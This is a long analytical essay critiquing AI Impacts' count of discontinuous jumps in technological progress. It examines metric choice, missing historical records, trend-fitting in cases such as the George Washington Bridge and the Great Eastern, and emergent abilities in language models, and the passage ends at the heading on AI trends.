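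AI Impacts leaves out first appearances, which every metric that starts at zero has. Including them would raise the count without helping to identify which technologies are unusual.

The exclusion also removes some cases that a forecaster might care about. AI Impacts considers whether a new technology could "start high", meaning that its first version is already far along on some scale. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of tiny ones first. Width is unimportant, but a technology might also start high on a measure that matters. We can't learn how often this happens from a base rate that ignores first appearances.

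AI Impacts replies that an important first appearance should also show up in some broader metric that people were already measuring. Nuclear weapons fit this well. Shah saw them as a count of bombs that starts from zero, but they also brought a jump in the energy in a kilogram of explosive, which was already above zero. The Wright brothers' aeroplane fits too, because it began powered flight but was no faster than a good ship, and Shah noted that it had little effect on anything people cared about.

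Polymerase chain reaction, the technique for copying DNA, is a harder case. Shah knew little about it, but he suspected that almost nobody had previously been trying to do what it does. If so, there may have been no earlier record to break, however useful the technique turned out to be. AI Impacts' reply works only if somebody had been measuring the broader goal, and AI Impacts accepts that it may not have looked properly at very broad metrics.

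### When any jump will do

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' count, had the opposite worry, that people who insist on one proper metric make jumps look too rare. The discussion was about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Shah judged it by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and thought it was probably on trend. Kokotajlo replied that no single metric was decisive. A model could be on trend in perplexity and still leap ahead in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and a leap in any strategically important ability would matter. (He agreed that GPT-3 itself probably hadn't made one.)

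If he is right, searching many metrics is the correct test, because a jump in any one of them would be enough to matter.

Shah and Kokotajlo are answering different questions. Shah wants to know how often a metric jumps when people are working hard to improve it, which would be 5% in the cotton gin example. Kokotajlo wants to know how often *at least one* important metric jumps, which would be up to 34%. Neither figure answers the other question, so a forecaster who worries about eight separate abilities should not be reassured by a 5% rate for each.

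Kokotajlo's question still needs a list of important abilities written in advance. Without one, a researcher can find something that jumped and then think of a reason it is important. The abilities on the list are also likely to be correlated, since the same model has all of them. The chance that at least one jumps would then be lower than the formula for independent metrics gives.

### Sudden abilities in language models

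Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability to the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%, its share of perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 3% and then 35%. The share of perfect answers seems to show a sudden breakthrough, although accuracy on each digit rose by 20 percentage points both times. A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation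 to Emergence* (2026) shows this with a score that rises smoothly with model size while the result switches from fail to pass.

Some jumps disappear under a metric that gives partial credit, but others remain, so the choice of metric doesn't explain all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that two such metrics still showed a tipping point on multiple-choice exams once the model's error in predicting text had fallen far enough.

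*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why both sides could be partly right. The researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The groups remained separate under a smooth measure of error, so the scoring had not created them. But the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump, even though the average over many models improved much more smoothly.

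Zhao and colleagues saw the same split when they partly reset a real language model 80 times and retrained it on multiple-choice questions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the result to the course of training. Across ten training runs at each of five model sizes, abilities appeared abruptly and at random moments, when a model learned which parts of a text to connect for the task. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

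These experiments measure progress by model size or training time, not calendar years, so an abrupt change in one of them need not be ten years ahead of any trend. They do show that changing the metric is a fair test of a jump, and that some jumps still appear under a different metric. Historians of technology can also change the metric, but they can't rerun events such as the laying of the first transatlantic cable.

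The same model can have more than one score on the same benchmark. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 90% with a harness its developer designed. Plotting earlier models' scores from the standard harness alongside the new model's score from the developer's harness would overstate progress by 30 percentage points.

### Fixing the metrics and reporting them all

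The usual remedy in psychology is to write down the analysis before collecting the data. This is harder in the history of technology, because researchers already know, for example, that nuclear weapons were extraordinarily powerful for their weight. They could instead use the same metrics for every technology, such as the best performance achieved to date, output per worker and cost per unit of output, and name one in advance as the main metric. These metrics would fit some technologies badly, but researchers could not change them to suit a particular case, such as the telegraph.

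The other remedy is to report every reasonable metric. Simmons and colleagues would require researchers to list all the variables they collected, and suggest starting the list with the word "only" to show that it is complete. For a count of jumps, the list should include metrics that the researchers dropped or found no data for. AI Impacts published many trends without jumps, but says it often set metrics aside or gave up on them.

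With a complete list, researchers could answer both Shah's question and Kokotajlo's. Suppose they measured three metrics for each of 100 technologies and found 15 jumps across 13 technologies. They could report that 5% of metrics jumped and that 13% of technologies jumped on at least one metric. They should not count a technology as a jump only if it jumped on every metric. By that standard, nuclear weapons would count as gradual progress, because a ton of explosive power cost no less in 1946 than in 1920.

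## What the historical record leaves out

Researchers can measure only the devices that somebody wrote about, even if they fix the metric in advance. Many inventions went unrecorded because they failed, stayed secret or seemed too ordinary to mention. Sources from before the nineteenth century are often poor, and some series have only one figure per century. Some of these gaps make jumps look larger or more common than they were, while others hide them.

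### Lost steps and lost feats

Most of AI Impacts' trends track the best performance so far, so omitting a device distorts them only if it was the best of its day. The effect then depends on what came next.

When an original invention's performance is missing from the record, the first improved version with known figures will seem to have made all the progress by itself. For example, AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* found no believable output figures for Whitney's original gin of 1793, only for improved copies from about two years later. Compared with the gins before Whitney's, the improved version is a jump of 23 years. But the original must have made some of that progress. If it made half, it was 13 years ahead of the trend, and the improved version was not a jump.

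Superconductors raise a similar question. The 1987 compound belongs to a family called cuprates. The first known cuprate, found in 1986, superconducted at around 30 kelvin, not far above the earlier trend, and the next at around 90. Grace wondered why chemists had found the least surprising one first. She guessed that many unsurprising cuprates exist, and that a substance becomes famous only if someone discovers it before a more exciting one.

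When the historical record omits an intermediate step, the count of large jumps can rise even as the total falls. A cuprate that superconducted at 60 kelvin would have broken the temperature record in early 1987 but attracted little notice a year later. If chemists had found one before the 90-kelvin compound, the same gain would have come in two steps of about 73 years of progress each, and AI Impacts would have counted two moderate jumps instead of one large one. Grace noticed a chart that places another material between the previous record holder and the 90-kelvin compound, but she doubted that it would change the conclusion.

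By contrast, a forgotten feat that nobody built on leaves no gap for a later researcher to notice. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for 40 years. If every trace of that ship had disappeared, the trend in ship size would look more regular, and the count would have two fewer large robust jumps. An equally unusual ship from the twelfth century could easily have vanished this way.

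Secrecy can also keep a technological jump out of the historical record. The German army dismantled its Paris Guns and never handed one over to the Allies, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to. Historians can estimate how high the gun fired only because its shells landed in Paris, about 75 miles away. A similar gun that was tested but never used in war might have left no evidence.

Nobody can say how many such feats are missing. Each one could turn a trend that seems smooth into one that jumped, so they are a particular problem for the view that AI Impacts' 32% is a ceiling. Lost steps are less of a problem for that view because they mostly make jumps look larger than they were.

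### The cotton gins of 1747 and 1788

The cotton gin data contain two jumps of more than 1,000 years, though these may only reflect missing records. Both jumps come from machines that few people have heard of. One was a foot-powered gin, which appears in the data in 1747. The other was Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin of 1788, which ran on animal, wind or water power.

The enormous sizes come partly from how slow the earlier progress looks. Before the foot gin, the amount of cotton that one worker could clean in a day seems to have risen by about 0.05% a year. At that rate, a gin only 65% better than the trend predicted would be 1,000 years early:

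> ln 1.65 ÷ ln 1.0005 ≈ 1,000 years

If forgotten machines had really been raising output by 0.5% a year, the same gain would equal 100 years of progress. At 4% a year, roughly the rate after 1747, it would equal 13. A gin missing from the record can therefore exaggerate a jump, both by widening the gap before the next known machine and by making the earlier trend look too slow.

The dates are uncertain too. AI Impacts dated each cotton gin by when somebody reported its output, because invention dates were hard to find. It also suspected that much of the improvement happened gradually, between the machines people considered separate inventions.

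AI Impacts relied heavily on *Inventing the Cotton Gin* by the historian Angela Lakwete. The earliest evidence she gives for a single-roller gin is a fifth-century Buddhist painting, but she thinks such gins could be prehistoric and that archaeologists may have overlooked them. She also sees the history of the gin in America as continuous, and objects that the usual story compresses 200 years of roller gins in North America into the moment when Whitney invented his gin.

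Whitney's fame has also affected what people know about him. According to Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single Handedly Started the Civil War*, he did not invent the cotton gin, and the stories of his youthful mechanical talent come from an admiring biography published in 1832, seven years after his death. Very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, according to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, the abstract of a research poster. A researcher who starts from a famous invention may therefore find plenty about the inventor but little about the machines just before it, which would make the invention look more sudden than it was.

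Successful inventors also leave behind their own claims. Whitney estimated that two people using his gin could each clean 1,250 pounds of cotton a day, together matching 100 people using foot gins. Later estimates for improved versions of his gin are below 400 pounds. AI Impacts treated his figure as an exaggeration and left it out. If output had been growing 4% a year, a threefold exaggeration would add 28 years of progress to the apparent size of a jump.

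The two jumps of a thousand years do not seem to be in AI Impacts' final tally either, since none of its performance proxies, which include cotton cleaned per worker per day, has a large jump. Including the two gins would raise the share of trends with a large discontinuity from 39% to 42%. Leaving them out is consistent with AI Impacts' rule against counting a point as a possible jump if the team expects that earlier data are missing. The rule avoids mistaking gaps in the data for jumps, but it can also remove real ones. A trend that loses its only jump this way is still counted as having none, although "unknown" would be more accurate.

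### Why most known jumps come after 1800

Nine of the ten events behind the large robust jumps happened after 1800. The exception is the Pyramid of Djoser. Grace offers two possible explanations: researchers have much more data about recent centuries, and progress has become faster.

One AI Impacts researcher said that it was often difficult to study progress from before about 1700 to 1800, and sometimes later. Most sources were vague, contradicted one another or showed clear signs of being unreliable. Even when the team had a good account of the best technology at one date, it struggled to establish the trend leading up to it. AI Impacts measures jumps against that earlier trend, so its rules almost guarantee that it will find few early ones.

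Tall structures provide a partial check, because researchers can still measure stone buildings from antiquity. In the trend for the tallest structure, AI Impacts found jumps of more than 1,000 years at two early pyramids and then no others until the Washington Monument in 1884. This suggests that the long quiet period is not just a product of poor sources. But this is only one trend, and tall wooden buildings could have disappeared without a trace.

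The second explanation needs qualifying, because faster progress doesn't necessarily produce more large jumps. If a whole trend ran ten times as fast, its jumps would come ten times as often, but each would represent a tenth as many years of progress, so an advance that had been 100 years ahead of the trend would be only ten years ahead. A change from slow to fast progress is more likely to produce large jumps, because researchers compare the first rapid advances with the old, slow rate. The Industrial Revolution might have caused many jumps in this way even if no single invention was exceptional.

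Grace found no obvious increase in jumps after 1800, though both explanations might lead us to expect one during the twentieth century, as records improved and technology advanced. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of any size, seven had happened by 1960. This could be luck. If such events were equally likely throughout the 120 years to 2020, at least seven of the nine would fall in the first half about 9% of the time. Some series also end too early to include recent jumps. The one for airspeed, for example, ends in 1976.

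Poor early data make it hard to state how often jumps happen per year. AI Impacts gives an average of 0.1% a year for large robust jumps when every trend has equal weight. When it pools all the years of all the trends, it gets a rate of about 0.02%, but warns that this depends heavily on how often it included thousands of poorly documented years at the start of a trend. For example, if one trend covers 100 years, another covers 5,000, and each contains one jump, the average of their rates is 0.51% a year, while the pooled rate is 0.04%. If nobody could have detected a jump in 4,000 years of the long trend, the calculation should exclude those years.

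### One figure per century

When measurements are far apart, a trend that starts growing faster can look as if it has jumped. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates of how many books Western Europe had produced in the previous 100 years, with one estimate per century up to 1500 and one every 50 years after that. Production doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and about every 43 years afterwards.

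Suppose that production never leapt, and simply began to grow at the faster rate just after one of the measurements. By the next measurement, *T* years later, it would have grown as much as it used to in *T* × 104 ÷ 43 years. Subtracting the years that actually passed gives

> apparent jump = *T* × (104 ÷ 43 − 1) ≈ 1.42 × *T*

The same change in growth therefore produces very different jumps, depending on how often somebody measured it:

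| Time between measurements | Apparent jump |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 142 years |
| 50 years | 71 years |
| 10 years | 14 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years |

A historian with yearly figures would find no discontinuity, while one with a figure per century would find a large one. The ten-year threshold falls at a gap of about seven years. (If the change came halfway between two measurements, the apparent jump at the next one would be half as large.)

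AI Impacts measured jumps of 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550. Only the last two came after Gutenberg's press, which dates from around 1439. By the formula, faster growth from 1439 onwards would explain at most about 87 of the 180 years and 71 of the 138. The rest could be a real leap, unusually fast growth in the first decades of printing (the 43-year doubling time is an average over three centuries), or errors in the estimates. The jumps of 900 and 1200 show that large jumps can appear in the series without a printing press.

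The estimates come from the economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden. For manuscripts, they started from a sample and applied many corrections for places and periods it represented badly. AI Impacts considers the resulting manuscript estimates extremely fragile. For printed books, Buringh and van Zanden counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by a cautious guess at the number of copies. They did not correct for books that have disappeared completely, so the rise after Gutenberg may have been steeper than the estimates show. The historical prices are no more reliable. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, found only 32 English book prices from before 1450 and could not fully allow for differences in the size and quality of the manuscripts.

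Book production seems to account for five of AI Impacts' 88 discontinuities and four of the 39 large ones. Grace judged none of the five robust, so they do not affect the 32%. Here she used judgement to catch a problem that could not be found by arithmetic, but it would be harder to spot in a series with a data point every ten or 20 years.

### Jumps that coarse dates hide

Wide gaps in the data can also hide a jump. If book production had suddenly gained 60 years of progress in 1310 and then stayed level for the rest of the century, the figure for 1400 would be below the old trend. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the years that passed, so it would miss the jump of about 60 years that yearly figures would show.

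When the date of an advance is uncertain, AI Impacts uses the latest possible one, which causes a related error. Each year between the true date and the assigned date takes a year off the measured size of the jump. Suppose an inventor built a machine in 1500 that was 40 years ahead of the trend, but the sources show only that it existed by 1550. The old trend would have reached the same level by 1540, so dating the machine to 1550 would hide the jump.

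That missing jump may reappear at the next machine. Suppose someone built a better one in 1560, and progress since 1500 had continued at the old rate. The new machine would be 60 years of progress ahead of the last one, but only ten years would seem to have passed between them. The formula would give a 50-year jump, and the wrong inventor would get credit for it. A late date can therefore leave the number of jumps unchanged but mislead anyone studying their causes.

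### Steps that arise by chance

A graph of the best performance so far stays level until somebody sets a new record, then jumps. Mathematicians have studied how such graphs behave when there is no underlying improvement and every record is due to luck.

Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, review the simplest case, in which every attempt is independent and equally likely to turn out well. The chance that the *k*th attempt sets a record is 1/*k*, because any of the *k* attempts so far is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records in *N* attempts is therefore

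> 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* ≈ ln *N* + 0.58

A hundred attempts produce about five records, counting the first attempt as one. The gaps between them are very uneven. In a long series, the longest-standing record lasts for about 62% of the attempts on average.

The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Records in Sequences of Random Variables* gives the example of the hottest day of each year in a city with a stable climate. On average, a person there will have seen two record years by the age of 4, three by 11, four by 31 and five by 83. Someone who looked only at the records might think the climate had changed quickly at first and then nearly stopped changing. Wergen (2012) notes in *Records in stochastic processes* that the average wait between records in this simple case is infinite, because a few waits are extremely long. A long gap between records is therefore weak evidence that a technology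 was stagnating, and the record that ends the gap need not be a breakthrough.

AI Impacts' formula handles long gaps fairly well because it subtracts them, but two records close together are more of a problem. Suppose a workshop builds one machine a year and never learns anything, so quality varies only by luck. If quality follows an exponential distribution, a common kind of random variation, each record beats the last by the same amount on average, which we can call one unit. The best of the first 100 machines will be about 4.2 units better than the first, which looks like progress of 0.042 units a year.

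Suppose the workshop built that best machine in year 100. An average step up from it equals nearly 24 years of progress at the apparent rate. If the step came within the next 13 years, AI Impacts' formula would count it as a discontinuity. The chance of a new record that soon is 13 in 113, or about 12%, even though the workshop has not improved.

Real technologies improve, which makes luck less important. Wergen explains that if the average attempt improves by a steady amount, the chance of a record stops falling and becomes constant. In one case he reviews, about one attempt in ten sets a record when the improvement per attempt is roughly a tenth of the random variation. Records then arrive fairly regularly, and an exceptionally large one is better evidence of a real change.

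To tell how much of a step was luck, a researcher needs to know how much ordinary attempts varied, but those attempts are the most likely to be missing from historical data. Wergen observes that people remember records longer than other measurements because records mark the limit of what has been possible. A list of the longest bridges may therefore be quite complete and still not show how much other bridges of the time varied in length.

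### Testing the damage on good data

Researchers could measure some of these effects by removing data from a good series. AI Impacts has several suitable ones, including the yearly chess ratings and the records for speed on land and in the air. Researchers could keep only one point every five or ten years to imitate sparse sampling, then repeat the calculation and compare the jumps with those in the full series.

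The airspeed record is a promising case because its growth changed abruptly. According to AI Impacts, the record rose by about 16 miles per hour each year until the British Fairey Delta 2 broke it in 1956, and by about 129 each year afterwards. The full series contains one discontinuity, of 19 years. By the same reasoning as for books, the change in growth could look like a jump of up to 35 years if the series had a point every five years, or up to 71 with a point every ten, provided the faster rate lasted that long. Growth in the land speed record changed even more sharply, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour each year. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity there when it treated the whole record as one linear trend, because the new records came so close together.

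Deleting devices at random would better imitate the loss of inventions. For example, researchers could remove a third of the known aircraft, identify which of the rest would have been record holders, and repeat this a thousand times. Some deletions would merge two small steps into a large jump, and others would remove a jump. Researchers could then see which effect was stronger in that series. This method could not account for aircraft that nobody recorded, and real losses are not random, since famous machines are more likely to survive in the sources.

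Professional historians could also fill some of the gaps. The researcher who described the poor early sources agreed that they would probably be good at sorting out some of the problems. The team had usually consulted subject experts only to check its findings, and had not asked them to collect data.

A simpler remedy is to count only jumps from well-documented periods, while still using older data to draw the trends. If AI Impacts had counted only jumps after 1800, it would have excluded the Pyramid of Djoser, which accounts for three of the 12 trends with a large robust jump. It would also have had to drop book production, whose series ends in 1800. Nine of the remaining 37 trends would then have such a jump, or 24% instead of 32%.

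A critic could object that 1800 was chosen after seeing where the jumps were. A rule based on data quality would be safer. Researchers could require, for instance, at least five measurements from independent sources in the 50 years before a possible jump, and apply the same test to periods with no apparent jump. They would then know in how many years of each trend a jump could have been detected, and a short or badly documented trend would no longer count as much as a long, complete one.

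## How the earlier trend is drawn

A jump is the distance between a new record and the trend extrapolated from earlier records. Even when those records are well established, the extrapolation depends on the researcher's choice of curve, starting date and rate. Two researchers with the same data can therefore disagree about whether a bridge was 132 or 54 years ahead of the trend.

### Rules for drawing a trend

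AI Impacts reconsidered the trend at every data point, using only the points before it. It assumed the trend was either linear or exponential unless the data very clearly followed another shape, and it did not usually look for a better fit. It tended to treat a trend that didn't bend upwards as linear, and it leaned towards exponential when it couldn't decide between the two.

The team calculated the rate from the first and last points of the period it had chosen, instead of fitting a line through all of them. For an exponential trend, the size of a jump is

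> size in years = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ *g* − years elapsed
>
> *g* = ln(last value ÷ first value) ÷ years between them

When progress seems to have sped up, AI Impacts generally keeps the old trend for the first two surprising points and starts a new trend at the third. Suppose a metric gains 1 unit a year for a century and then 10 units a year, with a new record every three years. The first fast record is 27 years ahead of the old trend. The second is 21 years ahead, because the first raised the average rate a little. The third is measured against the new rate and is exactly on trend. Switching after one surprising point would give a count of one jump instead of two, and never switching would give six.

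This rule affects one of Grace's findings. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If the relationship is real, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come. But the method itself creates some of the association, as the example above shows.

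### The George Washington Bridge

The George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931 with a main span of 1,067 metres. The previous record, set two years earlier by the Ambassador Bridge between the United States and Canada, was 564 metres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* puts the jump at 132 years. A straight line that starts from the Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales, which had a span of 176 metres in 1826, gives the same answer:

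> (564 − 176) ÷ 103 years ≈ 3.77 metres a year
>
> (1,067 − 564) ÷ 3.77 − 2 ≈ 132 years

An exponential curve through the same two bridges grows by about 1.13% a year, which makes the jump much smaller:

> ln(1,067 ÷ 564) ÷ 0.0113 − 2 ≈ 54 years

The bridge is therefore a large discontinuity when measured against one curve and a moderate one against the other. Counting it as moderate would lower the share of trends with a large robust jump from 32% to 29% (11 of 38).

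The starting date matters even more than the shape:

| Trend starts from the record of | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1430 | 586 years | 223 years |
| 1826 | 132 years | 54 years |
| 1869 | 166 years | 98 years |
| 1890 | 454 years | 312 years |

The last row is so high because the record grew by only 43 metres between 1890 and 1929.

Of the two curves from 1826, the straight line is better than the exponential. The Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 had a span of 486 metres, while the straight line puts the record for that year at 391 metres and the exponential at 335. Growth was slowing down before 1931, but an exponential curve speeds up. The linear figure of 132 years may even be too low, though AI Impacts warns that neither shape comes close to fitting the data.

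A line fitted through the nine records from 1826 to 1929 has almost the same slope as a line drawn between the end points. But the Ambassador Bridge was about 40 metres below the fitted line, so measuring from that line instead of from the last record would reduce the jump to about 120 years.

Including later bridges in the trend would reduce the jump much further. From 1826 to 1998, when the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan set a new record, the longest span grew by about 35 feet (10.7 metres) a year. At that rate, the George Washington Bridge was only 45 years early. AI Impacts was right not to use the later bridges, because a forecaster in 1929 could not have known about them.

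### What "robust" means

AI Impacts checked its bridge results by informally trying other straight lines. Five of the eight discontinuities stayed above ten years with every line it tried, and it described these as robust. The test did not include exponential curves.

The robust label in the overall count is a separate judgement. Grace thought the history of bridge spans was arguably full of discontinuities, but that only the George Washington Bridge was clearly far outside the earlier pattern. The Meidum Pyramid, the next record holder after the Pyramid of Djoser, was more than 1,000 years ahead of the trend, but she did not call that jump robust because it was unclear how the trend should have continued after the first great pyramid.

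These judgements are sensible and account for problems that the size formula ignores. But another person might judge differently, and Grace knew which technology she was looking at and what happened next. Researchers could test the label by showing several people only the earlier records, without naming the technology, and asking each to draw a range for the next record. A jump would be robust if it fell outside nearly everyone's range.

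### Ships that should have become infinitely large

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* tracks the British Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876, using two measures. One is an old estimate of cargo capacity in tons, based on a ship's length and width. The other is displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. AI Impacts treated both trends as linear until about 1800 and exponential afterwards, and found eleven jumps in capacity and six in displacement.

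(Its accounts are not quite consistent. One passage gives ten jumps in capacity, possibly because one of the eleven is exactly at the ten-year threshold, and Grace's essay gives the two totals as eight and eleven.)

All these jumps disappear if the trends are hyperbolic. A hyperbola rises more and more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date. AI Impacts noticed that 1 ÷ tonnage³ had been falling in nearly a straight line. For a curve of this kind,

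> size in years = (1 ÷ last value³ − 1 ÷ new value³) ÷ *k* − years elapsed

where *k* is the amount by which 1 ÷ value³ had been falling each year. The largest jump in the Navy's tonnage, made by the iron-hulled Warrior in 1860, drops from 77 years to less than ten.

The Great Eastern was a civilian ship, but AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it used the Navy's trend as a substitute. The overall record could never be lower than the Navy's, and three years before the Great Eastern the largest ship in the world was only about 4% larger than the largest warship. The overall record therefore can't have been growing much faster than the Navy's.

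AI Impacts reports that the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead in capacity and 407 in displacement on an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbola. The same capacity data support several other answers:

| Curve through the Navy's records | Size of the Great Eastern's jump |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 1637 | about 1,790 years |
| Exponential from 1637 | 416 years |
| Hyperbola from 1637, with 1 ÷ tonnage falling steadily | about 115 years |
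| Exponential from 1832 | about 112 years |
| Hyperbola from 1637, with 1 ÷ tonnage³ falling steadily | 11 years |

Only the last curve makes the jump moderate, and it would have done so for a ship of any size. The curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so even an infinitely large ship in 1858 would have been just 11 years early. In general, if a metric has grown by a factor of *R* in *T* years, a cubic hyperbola through the two end points reaches infinity after another

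> *T* ÷ (*R*³ − 1) years

A hyperbolic trend limits how large a later jump can be. Explosives became roughly four times as effective in the thousand years before nuclear weapons, so on a cubic hyperbola the first nuclear weapon could have been at most 16 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts puts it about 7,000 years ahead. The cubic hyperbola would be a poor default because it can make a jump that large look small.

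The hyperbola is more convincing for the Navy's earlier ships. In 1804 the curve still had about 50 years left, so it could have shown a large jump, but measured against it, the Hibernia's jump that year shrinks from 25 years to three. This suggests that many of the Navy's moderate jumps were part of a fairly smooth acceleration. However, AI Impacts chose the curve after seeing the data and knows of no reason for ship size to follow it. The curve also stopped fitting soon afterwards, since the Great Eastern held most of its size records for decades.

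Grace was struck that the Great Eastern, an absurdly large and unprofitable ship, appeared within a decade or two of the date when the trend implied arbitrarily large ships. She wondered whether the forces behind the trend had pushed shipbuilders to build larger ships until they reached some new limit. If so, the Great Eastern may be a sign that the trend was breaking down.

One can also measure a jump without choosing a curve, by counting the years until someone else surpassed it. AI Impacts reports Sempere's finding that no ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length for 41 years, and Sempere's own *Discontinuous Progress* puts the jump in length at about 40 years. By this method, the George Washington Bridge was only six years early, because the Golden Gate Bridge surpassed it in 1937. However, the method understates jumps that inspire imitators and overstates those that nobody wants to repeat.

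### Dividing a trend into pieces

A researcher can also create or remove jumps by splitting a record into several periods. The land speed record has no discontinuities when measured against a single straight line, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it used several lines. Jet-propelled cars made all four.

The difference comes from the slow periods. Just before jet cars took over, the record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year. At that rate, a car that beat a year-old record by 20 miles per hour would be ten years ahead of the trend. A single trend line averages the slow and fast periods, so its rate is higher and the same gain represents fewer years. The first jet car to hold the record was not a discontinuity whichever way the trend is drawn.

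Telecommunications raises the opposite worry, that a flexible curve can make rapid progress look smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuities on any of three measures. (AI Impacts noted in 2023 that the work contains uncorrected errors, but that they probably don't affect this conclusion.) Rohin Shah, discussing radio, sympathised with critics of a double exponential curve that he said AI Impacts had chosen. On such a curve, the growth rate grows exponentially, so a metric might improve tenfold in one decade, a hundredfold in the next and ten-thousandfold in the one after that. Shah said he definitely would not have chosen this shape before seeing the data.

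If AI Impacts did rely on that curve, it was more lenient with telecommunications than with ships. For ships, it counted the 17 jumps from the exponential trend even though fitting a hyperbola removed them. Either choice is defensible, but a count should use the same policy throughout.

Across the whole investigation, trends with an unclear shape were much more likely to have discontinuities. Grace reported that ten trends looked linear at some points and exponential at others, and that all ten had discontinuities. Trends that looked consistently linear or consistently exponential were about half as likely to have one. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if shape and discontinuities were unrelated, ten trends picked at random from the 38 would all have discontinuities only about once in 2,600 tries.

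A real jump can make a straight trend look curved afterwards, and a badly fitting curve can produce apparent jumps, so it is less clear which causes which. Researchers could separate these cases by recording the trend shape they would have chosen just before each jump and checking how well it had predicted the previous few records.

### A hundred years at different speeds

AI Impacts used the same thresholds, ten years and 100 years, for every technology. In a slow field, a modest improvement can pass them. In a fast one, almost nothing can:

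| Previous growth | Improvement over trend needed for a 10-year jump | For a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 5% a year | 1.6 times | 130 times |
| 40% a year | 29 times | 4 × 10¹⁴ times |
| Doubling every year | 1,024 times | 1.3 × 10³⁰ times |

A sudden tenfold improvement would equal 230 years of progress in a field that grows by 1% a year, but only seven years in one that grows by 40%. It would count as a large discontinuity in the first field but not as a discontinuity in the second.

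A commenter on Grace's essay objected that this rules out most recent technologies and suggested replacing calendar years with some measure of general technological progress. The commenter suspected that AlexNet, a 2012 image-labelling network, would then count as a jump.

Years are still a natural unit for some purposes. A government preparing for a new weapon needs to know how much sooner than expected the weapon might arrive. If a thousandfold improvement comes only two years early, the government may have nearly as much time as it had planned for. But people may also care about the size of the change itself. A medicine that suddenly works ten times as well is remarkable even if earlier medicines had been improving quickly.

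The 32% therefore combines slow metrics, for which a large jump is fairly easy, with fast ones, for which it is nearly impossible. In some of the 18 trends without a discontinuity, the technology may have been improving too quickly for one to register. For a fast-moving field, the overall share is probably too high if a jump means 100 years of progress, and may be too low if it means a tenfold improvement. Reporting each jump both in years and as a multiple of the expected value would let forecasters use whichever measure they need.

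### Testing for a break when the date is unknown

Economists have a similar problem when they ask whether a country's growth trend changed. As with the choice of metric, an ordinary statistical test is valid only if the researcher chose the date of the suspected change in advance, but people usually test the date where the graph seems to bend.

Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews dealt with this in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock, and the Unit-Root Hypothesis* (1992). Earlier work had treated the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973 as break dates fixed in advance. Zivot and Andrews instead chose the date most favourable to a break and required stronger evidence to compensate. The economist Lawrence Christiano (not the Paul Christiano of the 2021 debates) made the same point in *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1992). After allowing for the search for a break date, he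 found that the evidence did not justify abandoning an unbroken trend for postwar American output.

The bridges show how much stricter the standard becomes. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span rose in eight steps, which together added 388 metres. The George Washington Bridge added 503 metres in a ninth. Suppose there was no real break and the steps simply varied by luck, following the exponential distribution. For one particular step named in advance, the chance of its making up so much of the total is

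> (388 ÷ 891)⁸ ≈ 0.13%

But someone searching for jumps would have noticed an equally large step anywhere in the series. Allowing for all nine steps raises the chance to

> 9 × 0.13% ≈ 1.2%

The George Washington Bridge still passes the usual 5% test, so the search within its own series doesn't explain it away.

AI Impacts also searched 38 trends. If all of them had been like the bridges, at least one would contain a step this extreme about 36% of the time by luck alone. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a higher threshold, which the bridge would have met only with a span of about 1,350 metres, longer than the Golden Gate. On average, luck would produce fewer than one such step in 38 trends, so it could explain the bridge but is very unlikely to explain a dozen similar cases.

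These figures depend on the assumption that the sizes of the steps follow an exponential distribution and are unrelated to the time between them. A proper test would estimate the ordinary variation from the earlier records, simulate many series without a break, search each in the same way as the real one, and count how often the biggest jump was as large as the real one. That requires a reasonable number of earlier points. AI Impacts was willing to measure a jump with as few as two, which is enough to draw a line but not to estimate how far records normally stray from it.

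### The same choices in AI trends

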